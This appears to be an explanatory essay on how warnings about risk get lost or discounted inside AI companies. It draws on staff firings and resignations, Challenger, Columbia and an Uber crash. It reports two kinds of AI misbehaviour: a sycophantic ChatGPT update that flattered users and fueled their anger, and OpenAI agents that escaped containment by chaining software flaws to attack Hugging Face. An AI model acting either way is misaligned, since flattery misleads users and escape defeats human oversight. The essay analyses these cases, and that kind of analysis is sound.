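Mikita Balesni drafted a proposal that companies should not build models whose notes humans can't read. He told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Hindustan Times, that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorized him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had also brought in Greenblatt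 to help read the logs. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and had argued inside the company that METR might get too little access. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe, and she wanted AI development to slow down.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", and within weeks the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

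OpenAI gave its fullest account on October 9, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders stood by the accusation that the three had mishandled information, and said there had been "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their letter to the company's oversight bodies. They also said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it forgave mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it fired the researchers.

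The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he calls the firing "pretextual".

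Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues write that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. They also say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. The reason for Wang's dismissal is therefore the least clear of the three.

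All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they and Greenblatt deny being The Information's source. OpenAI did not say in its statement what information they had mishandled or who had received it, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* also points out. The House Democrats asked for these details by November 13. Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule about messaging apps and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how the company treated other employees who used Signal in the same way. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

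Korbak says he has heard about the fear inside OpenAI directly from former colleagues. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer addressed the dismissals at a New York City Council hearing on October 5. Dwyer said she had not been involved in them but that the company had strong policies against retaliation. Those policies may not help much if the rules on sensitive information are unclear. Safety staff often have to work with outsiders, so they are more likely than most employees to break such a rule without realizing it. A company can therefore make safety work riskier for its staff even if it never punishes anyone for objecting.

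In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for leaking information. Both had worked on the team Leike co-led, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

One of the three researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that the access they provide falls well short of what Altman had promised.

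### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He had trained models there and at OpenAI, and he announced his resignation in posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

People tend to believe a warning more when the person giving it has lost something by doing so. Coxon gave up shares that could have been worth a great deal, and his OpenAI holding would also lose value if AI companies did. He owned part of a competitor, which a cynic could see as a motive, but he criticized that competitor just as harshly.

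His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". So his resignation is not an example of a company overriding a particular warning.

At the New York hearing, Coxon said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed within days of his resignation that AI development needed to slow down. Other events, including the Hugging Face attack, were also pushing them toward that view. Still, Coxon, a little-known engineer, probably had more influence in the week he resigned than in the four months before it.

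### Who is left

Resignations can also make a company more confident. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's quality may be the first to leave when that quality declines, which deprives the organization of its strongest critics.

Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers think there is a 20% chance that its next model is dangerous, and the other 70 put it at 2%. The average estimate is 7.4%. Each year 40% of the doubters leave, along with 10% of the others, and the company doesn't replace them. After two years, doubters make up 16% of those who remain, and the average is 4.9%. This is below the 5% threshold from Carlsmith's problem, so a company that went by the average would now launch the model when it wouldn't have before, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new about the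 model.

OpenAI lost many of its doubters in 2024. The publication Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left, including two the company reportedly fired. In November 2023, after the board removed Altman, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. At least four of the eight appear not to have signed. The company had therefore lost people willing to disagree with nearly everyone around them, and that willingness may be harder to replace than technical skill.

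But the selection is far from complete, since hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Doubters who stay can still influence a launch, and some who leave advise governments or inspect models from outside. But when they leave, the company loses their ability to object early, while the details are still confidential.

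### Incentives for caution

Companies also have selfish reasons to listen to doubters. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped attract Coxon, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A company that loses that reputation will find it harder to hire people like him. Researchers also have other options, since Meta has offered some of the best ones packages worth $300 million. An employee who can easily find another job risks less by objecting, and a manager who wants to keep them has reason to listen.

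The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. This could offset some of the shares and salary that whistleblowers stand to lose, but it would not help an employee whose company releases a dangerous model without breaking any law.

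Many staff care about more than money. Kokotajlo and Coxon were prepared to give up equity, and some of the OpenAI employees who sold shares in 2025 put other shares into charitable funds. Anthropic says it is taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Employees who joined because they believe in such commitments can embarrass the company if it breaks them.

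A sense of mission can also motivate a launch. In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but felt they had to get there first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. An employee who believes this may share a tester's doubts about a model and still want to release it, because holding it back would give the lead to a company they trust less.

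## How warnings are lost or discounted on the way to decision-makers

An employee who accepts the risk of objecting usually tells a colleague or a direct manager. The executives who decide on the launch may be several levels higher, and a warning can weaken on its way to them even if nobody wants to hide anything.

### Structural secrecy

The structure of a large organization can keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, which Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls structural secrecy. She distinguishes it from individual secrecy, in which people deliberately keep bad news from their bosses. In a large organization most people can't see what most others are doing, so they depend on what others tell them. Specialists know things their managers have no time to learn, and they write in a language that outsiders can misread. Sending everyone more documents doesn't help, because people stop reading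 them. Executive summaries are shorter, but they leave information out.

NASA had a procedure to keep warnings from being lost. Before each shuttle flight, engineers had to defend their risk assessments to people from outside their group, whose job was to find flaws. The argument could last all day and fill a thick package of charts at the lowest level, but it took ten minutes and two pages at the top. Senior officials knew about the damaged boosters, but the engineers did not fully understand why the boosters behaved as they did, and Vaughan found that the people above them could challenge only what the engineers presented. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel inspected only occasionally. The reviews therefore confirmed the engineers' judgment flight after flight.

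NASA's engineers and managers also agreed that measurements and calculations were better evidence than an experienced person's sense that something was wrong. Vaughan describes this as a "trust in numbers", which is common throughout engineering. It is one reason the engineers' unquantified worry about the cold did not stop the Challenger launch.

Readers can also miss a caveat because of where it appears in a document. In January 2003, while the shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers at the contractor Boeing assessed the damage from a piece of foam that had struck its wing at launch. In the title of one slide, they wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that their estimate erred on the side of safety. The statistician Edward Tufte later pointed out that the last line of the slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the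 tests. A manager who read only the title would have felt reassured. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

### A caveat on its way through four reports

Suppose a tester at an AI company reads 500 records of a new model's behavior. In 60 of them the model seems to have noticed it was being tested, and it behaved better in those than in the rest. The tester writes that the good results may be misleading. Her team's report says "some awareness of testing may affect results". The safety reviewers mention "minor limits to the realism of the tests" in their memo. The summary for executives says the model passed. Each writer had to shorten a long document, and none of them wrote anything false.

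If each of four writers keeps a caveat with probability 0.7, the chance that it reaches the top is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24.$$

If a tester's caveat has to pass through four reports, and each writer has a 70% chance of keeping it, it has only a 24% chance of reaching the executives. Even if each writer kept it 90% of the time, it would still be lost in about a third of cases. In the 70% case, a second, separate chain of four reports would raise the chance of at least one copy arriving from 24% to 42%. A single report sent straight from the tester to the executives would raise it to 70%.

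Executives can also use the calculation to judge how much a clean summary should reassure them. Suppose staff at the bottom of the chain write down a serious caveat for 30 of every 100 models, and about 7 of those caveats reach the chief executive. She then receives about 93 clean summaries, but about 23 of them are for models with a serious problem that her staff have documented. That is about 25%, not much lower than the 30% she could have assumed without reading anything.

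The calculation assumes that the four writers decide independently. Real writers probably keep the most alarming caveats more often than the others, which makes those caveats more likely to reach decision-makers. But the writers may also all know what their bosses hope to read, in which case they will repeatedly drop the same kinds of caveat.

### What employees decide not to say

Some information never gets into the first report. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed an explanation in *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper without data of its own. They argue that many managers fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers don't share decision-making or ask for criticism. Their employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. New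 employees can pick up this belief from colleagues without testing it.

The two researchers and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The sample was small, and nearly everyone has probably kept quiet about something over a long career.

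James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked more closely at the beliefs themselves in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They began with interviews of 190 people at a large technology company and went on to surveys of other working adults. They identified five rules that people took for granted:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
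- You should never go over the boss's head.
- You should never embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People who believed these rules more strongly reported staying silent more often, even after the researchers accounted for other influences, such as what their boss was like. The surveys relied on people's own reports and can't prove that the beliefs caused the silence. Some of the beliefs may also be correct.

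The rule about solid data matters most for AI testing. A tester who feels uneasy about a model but can't measure the problem may drop the matter before any manager asks for a number. Similarly, Vaughan reports that some people at the meeting on the eve of the Challenger launch had information that might have changed the outcome, but kept it to themselves because they hadn't worked on the boosters recently enough.

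Encouraging people to speak up would help with this kind of silence. It does less about structural secrecy, because the Challenger engineers did raise their concerns, as the website Psych Safety points out. Managers can make both problems worse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's chief operating officer once named her conference room "Only Good News". The name may have been a joke, but employees had to report problems in that room.

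### The email at Uber

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on test operations for Uber's self-driving cars, bypassed the chain of reports. He emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, along with the unit's vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). The news site The Information published the email that December.

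Before a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, Miller, a manager at the company, sent executives an 890-word email saying that the self-driving unit had to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety", according to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports that he wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that the cars were hitting something nearly every 15,000 miles. He also complained that Uber had not properly investigated near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*.

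Miller was worried about the cars' human operators as well as the software. The operators were supposed to take over when the computer made a mistake, but he said that some lacked proper training and kept their jobs "even if they repeatedly screwed up", as quoted in Highways Magazine's *Uber exec “warned of safety dangers before fatal crash* (2018). Uber had cut the number of operators from two per car to one the previous autumn. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller wanted the second one back.

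Five days later one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* reports that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down and glanced up less than a second before the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in late 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which had led to poor risk assessment, weak oversight of the operators and too little effort to keep them from becoming complacent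 while the car drove itself. The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and its managers rarely watched the available video of operators at work.

The board and Miller largely agreed about the operators and their supervisors. Nothing in the published parts of his email suggests that he had spotted the particular software fault. Five days was too little time to hire and train a second operator for every car, although Uber could have parked the cars in an afternoon, as it did after the crash.

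Miller's emailed warning reached the right executives and included figures, but Uber had no safety manager responsible for deciding whether those figures were bad enough to stop the tests. The executives could therefore treat the email as one manager's opinion.

Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Kroll and colleagues cite the crash as an example of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. A company has less reason to find out what happened to the email when the driver takes all the blame.

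### The ChatGPT update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's executives received a much vaguer warning in April 2025, shortly before updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

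OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring the answers they write and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the effect of the main score that limited sycophancy.

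Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in four ways. It ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as math and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

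OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against otherwise good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

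The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

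The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the model's flattery. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better user ratings, and the same kind of ratings helped decide whether it passed, so flattery would help it in both training and testing.

OpenAI's account may understate how clear the warning was. The company says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that the team responsible for the model's behavior had found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. If that is right, the testers had described the problem fairly well and lacked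 only a measurement of it.

Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look ...". It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model early and comment on it.

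This is a concession to testers who can't prove what they sense. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, and its reviewers will still weigh testers' impressions against the numbers before each launch. Kroll and colleagues argue that letting people raise a concern changes little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Otherwise, testers have to persuade the reviewers again before each launch.

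### When a hunch should count

At both companies, people who worked closely with the system noticed something that others did not treat as a reason to stop. At OpenAI, they had an impression, while supporters of the launch had test results. A manager who follows test results can defend the decision even if it goes wrong.

Uber fits this pattern less well because Miller had figures. But they mostly described minor damage, and his conclusion that the program was dangerous was still a matter of judgment. Precise measurements can also be discounted. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

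Still, organizations need some way of discounting hunches, because many are wrong and others can't check them the way they can rerun a test. If a vague objection were enough to stop a launch, employees could also use one to block a project they disliked for other reasons. *NASA Cultures* (2006) summarizes the political scientist Todd La Porte's related view that a shuttle that never launches is as much a failure for NASA as one that crashes. OpenAI's decision also looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time, when "slightly off" could have meant something as minor as too many exclamation marks.

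The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors of intuition, while fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is reliable where the world is regular enough to learn from and people have had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Testers who have talked to many versions of ChatGPT and seen how users reacted meet these conditions fairly well when they judge its tone. Nobody meets them when judging whether a model would try to escape human control, since hardly anyone has had the practice. A tester's feeling about that danger is therefore weak evidence, whether it is reassuring or alarming.

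Vaughan thinks NASA was right to demand rigorous numbers from people who wanted to launch. But in unfamiliar conditions, she thinks it should have accepted the observations and intuitions of the engineers closest to the hardware as a reason to wait. In practice, NASA was sometimes more lenient toward people who wanted to launch than toward those who wanted to wait. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) criticizes the shuttle program's safety staff for frequently accepting critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support".

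A company can often turn a hunch into a quick test, so Vaughan's rule doesn't have to mean a long delay for every hunch. OpenAI, for example, could have given the old and new versions of GPT-4o the same hundred bad business plans and counted how many each version praised.

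## How repeated success lowers the safety standard

The space shuttle's record made it harder for engineers to argue that the cold was a danger on the eve of the Challenger launch. The shuttle had returned from all 24 of its earlier flights, although its boosters were often damaged. Vaughan used this case to develop the idea of normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

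### The seals on the booster rockets

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings at all, so the original standard was that the rings should show no damage.

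Tests cast doubt on the joint before the shuttle flew. In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened slightly when it should have closed, and later tests showed that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. But Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos of protest, in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either.

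On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty that shielded the rings and began testing how workers applied it. A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not rely on the backup ring once the joint had opened. NASA then reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The agency kept flying by waiving its own requirements for the rings, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains.

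The damage became more common and appeared in new places, though the second flight's burn remained the worst on a primary ring in that type of joint. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and gas got past a primary ring and reached the backup. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings. But nobody hurried to get it, because the backup was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

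Later that year, engineers found a joint in a booster's nozzle where the primary ring had failed and gas had eroded the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

### How the baseline moved

In her 1996 book on the launch, Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA's engineers and managers went through again and again:

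1. Engineers see a sign of possible danger, such as a burned ring.
2. They officially record it as a problem.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted instead of against the original design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this shifting standard to "an elastic waistband" because it stretched to include larger departures from the design. The first acceptance was the turning point because it rested on an analysis that the joint could tolerate some burning, and another burned O-ring then seemed to confirm that analysis.

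Small increases in the damage reviewers accept can add up quickly. Suppose reviewers will accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted so far. After ten rounds at that limit, they accept damage about six times as bad as at the start ($1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$), although no reviewer approved more than a 20% increase. If they had compared each case with the first one, they would have noticed the change much sooner.

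Vaughan gives several reasons why the engineers did not see the damage as a warning. After a flight with burned rings, the next one often had less damage or none, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. The worst incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that they seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage turned up on most flights, it looked like normal behavior for the machine. NASA did ground the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, so its managers were not simply indifferent to danger.

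The engineers also had a biased sample, because they were learning how rings fail only from rings that had held. Vaughan explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that they could not monitor the rings during a flight and had to wait for the vehicle to return.

None of these steps required anyone to break a rule. At NASA a waiver was a formal procedure, though it sounds like a violation to an outsider. Following procedure also made people more confident, because they believed that obeying every rule meant they had done all they could for safety.

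### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, heard that the temperature at the launch site could fall to 18°F overnight. He called in the company's engineers, who were alarmed because the forecast was far below anything they had data for. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the site, asked for a teleconference with Marshall. He wanted the engineers, not the program managers, to make the decision.

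After the first call, which began at 5:45 p.m., two Marshall managers disagreed about what they had heard. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was raising questions that needed a closer look and decided not to inform the next level of management.

On the second call, at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F. Its engineer Roger Boisjoly presented a chart copied word for word from an earlier briefing in Washington. The chart listed his main worries about the joint, but it also gave the company's reasons for continuing to fly. He told the commission that those reasons had satisfied him only within the range of conditions their data covered. Because the engineers had accepted burned rings for years, they now had to explain why this flight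 was different, and they had few cold-weather measurements to prove it.

Thiokol's side then left the call to confer. Its managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, which surprised the Presidential Commission. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died. One of the managers responsible for the boosters later said they had thought they were taking "essentially the same risk" as on every flight since they first saw erosion.

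### Bad communication or a bad baseline

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the decision to launch was flawed. NASA's most senior shuttle managers made it without knowing about the launch constraint, the six waivers or the continuing opposition of Thiokol's engineers. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-rings, but the commission found no mention of them in the readiness reviews for this flight.

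Journalists and academics mostly built on the commission's evidence and elaborated its explanation, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. The many later accounts that blame bad communication therefore do not independently confirm that explanation.

In Vaughan's account, everyone at NASA knew that the rings were eroding, but they had come to define the risk as acceptable. After reading the commission's interviews in the National Archives, she concluded that its members had not understood the technical language that NASA's managers used. If she is right, even with better reporting, senior managers would mostly have heard that the rings were safe enough. She also points out that after the accident NASA moved or retired the managers involved and tightened its procedures, yet it lost Columbia 17 years later to another fault it had come to accept. The Columbia board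 reached much the same conclusion, though Vaughan worked on its staff and its chapter on the two accidents uses her ideas.

The two accounts agree on more of the history than this suggests. The commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had responded to damage by increasing the amount they called acceptable. It was right that senior managers didn't know specific facts, such as the waivers, that could have led them to ask questions. The accounts differ more over the remedy, because replacing managers or improving their reports does not restore the original standard.

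The acceptance was also less complete than Vaughan's account can make it sound. Ray objected to the joint four years before the first flight, and some Thiokol engineers grew increasingly worried during 1985. Not all of these people had accepted the lower official standard. An AI company could likewise come to treat a risk as normal while some of its staff still consider it unacceptable.

### What 24 good flights can prove

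A run of successes is evidence of safety, but people easily overestimate how much. Suppose every flight has the same chance $p$ of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 flights without a disaster is then $(1-p)^{24}$. To find how high $p$ could be before such a record became very surprising, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{24}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/24}\approx 0.117.$$

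Even with a nearly 12% chance of crashing on each flight, the shuttle would have had a 5% chance of surviving its first 24 flights. Statisticians call this crash rate the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of successes gives a quick estimate of it.

| True chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 flights without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 29% |
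| 10% | 8% |

The actual risk was probably much lower than the upper bound, since the shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1.5%. But NASA's managers could not have known that from 24 flights.

The record was good evidence against a terrible design. If engineers had initially considered disaster rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 flights equally likely, 24 successes should have made them 91% confident in the lower rate. But if they had been choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the same successes should have made them only 55% confident in the lower rate. Bringing the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate down to 1% would take 299 flights without a disaster, and bringing it down to 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

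The evidence on the O-rings was even weaker. The rings had eroded on only 14 of the 24 flights, so only those 14 tested whether the shuttle could survive erosion. The upper bound on the chance that a flight with eroded rings would end in disaster was therefore about 19%.

All these figures hold only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. No shuttle had launched at close to 36°F, so the earlier successes could not rule out even a high risk of failure at that temperature.

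### Each new AI model is a new condition

Suppose an AI company has released ten models without a catastrophe. Even if the ten had been identical, the upper bound on the risk per release would be 26%. But each model could do things that the previous one could not, and the next will be different again.

Someone at the company could reply that a single model handles millions of conversations, far more experience than NASA ever had. For ordinary faults, that is a good argument. If a fault could appear in any conversation and a million representative conversations pass without it, the upper bound on its rate is about three in a million.

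The argument from past success fails for dangers that depend on a new ability. A model that can't break out of its test environment will have a clean record whether or not it would try to. If ten such models are released and the eleventh can break out, the first ten releases don't show whether it will. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped by exploiting several software flaws in sequence, which the company's models of a few years earlier probably couldn't have done. A long period without escapes could therefore have been due more to the models' lack of skill than to strong safeguards.

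### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have applied Vaughan's idea beyond NASA. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and found 147 papers, of which 33 met their criteria. The papers cover health care, oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, railways, firefighting and other dangerous work.

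In one of the railway studies, drivers on some routes passed so many caution signals that driving under a warning had become routine. Hospital staff sometimes disconnect a patient's monitors before the anesthesia has fully worn off, to free the operating room sooner. New safety equipment can also make people feel protected enough to skip older precautions. An AI company could make the same mistake by adding a monitoring system and then relaxing its testing.

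The reviewers used these papers to model a cycle in which people take a shortcut under pressure to produce, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that the old rule was too strict. The shortcut becomes normal, and the next one starts from that lower standard. The cycle continues until something goes wrong or someone intervenes before it does.

The review shows that the idea is useful in many settings, but not how common the process is. The reviewers searched for papers that used the term or a close variant, so they would have missed cases in which repeated success did no harm. Most of the literature is conceptual, and the reviewers did not rate the quality of individual studies. Of the 33 papers, 14 were about health care and one was about nuclear power. Production pressure came up in 11 of the health care papers. People growing used to risk came up in only three of them, compared with eight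 of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

Some of the old rules are too strict. Hospital staff often say they skip a step because it is useless or adds to a patient's discomfort, and they may be right. An organization that never relaxed a rule after good experience would become very slow without becoming much safer. Revising a standard in light of experience can be learning or drift, and the two feel alike to the people doing it.

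### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the organizations building AI are prone to the same drift. From Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they draw four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success gives false assurance.
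- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who decide.
- Independent oversight weakens as the overseers come to depend on those they oversee.

Three Mile Island shows that safety standards can drift in daily operation as well as at launches. The plant's operators had come to handle small faults informally, without reporting or analyzing them. When an unusual combination of faults occurred, the written procedures no longer matched how the operators worked, and nobody understood what was happening inside the reactor.

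The researchers think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA was. The companies are young, they face all four mechanisms at once, and their systems are harder to inspect than a rubber O-ring. The companies also judge whether they have complied with their own safety frameworks. The researchers recommend requiring new evidence of safety for each generation of models, however well the last one did.

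The paper calls the inference from past success to safety "logically invalid", which goes too far, since past success is still weak evidence of safety. A larger problem is that all three of its cases ended in disaster, so the sample leaves out companies that went through the same four mechanisms without an accident. The researchers say their cases cannot show how often drift leads to failure.

Barkett and colleagues also admit that they have no "smoking gun" for AI companies. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their rules, but both could also happen at organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. And people at AI companies know much more about this danger than NASA's staff did before Challenger. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if the organization's structure stays the same, but acknowledge that this is hard to verify.

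One proposed way to tell learning from drift is to look at when and how companies revise their safety frameworks. A company that is learning should revise its framework after new information about safety emerges, making its thresholds stronger or more precise. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves and use more permissive language.

### Two revised safety frameworks

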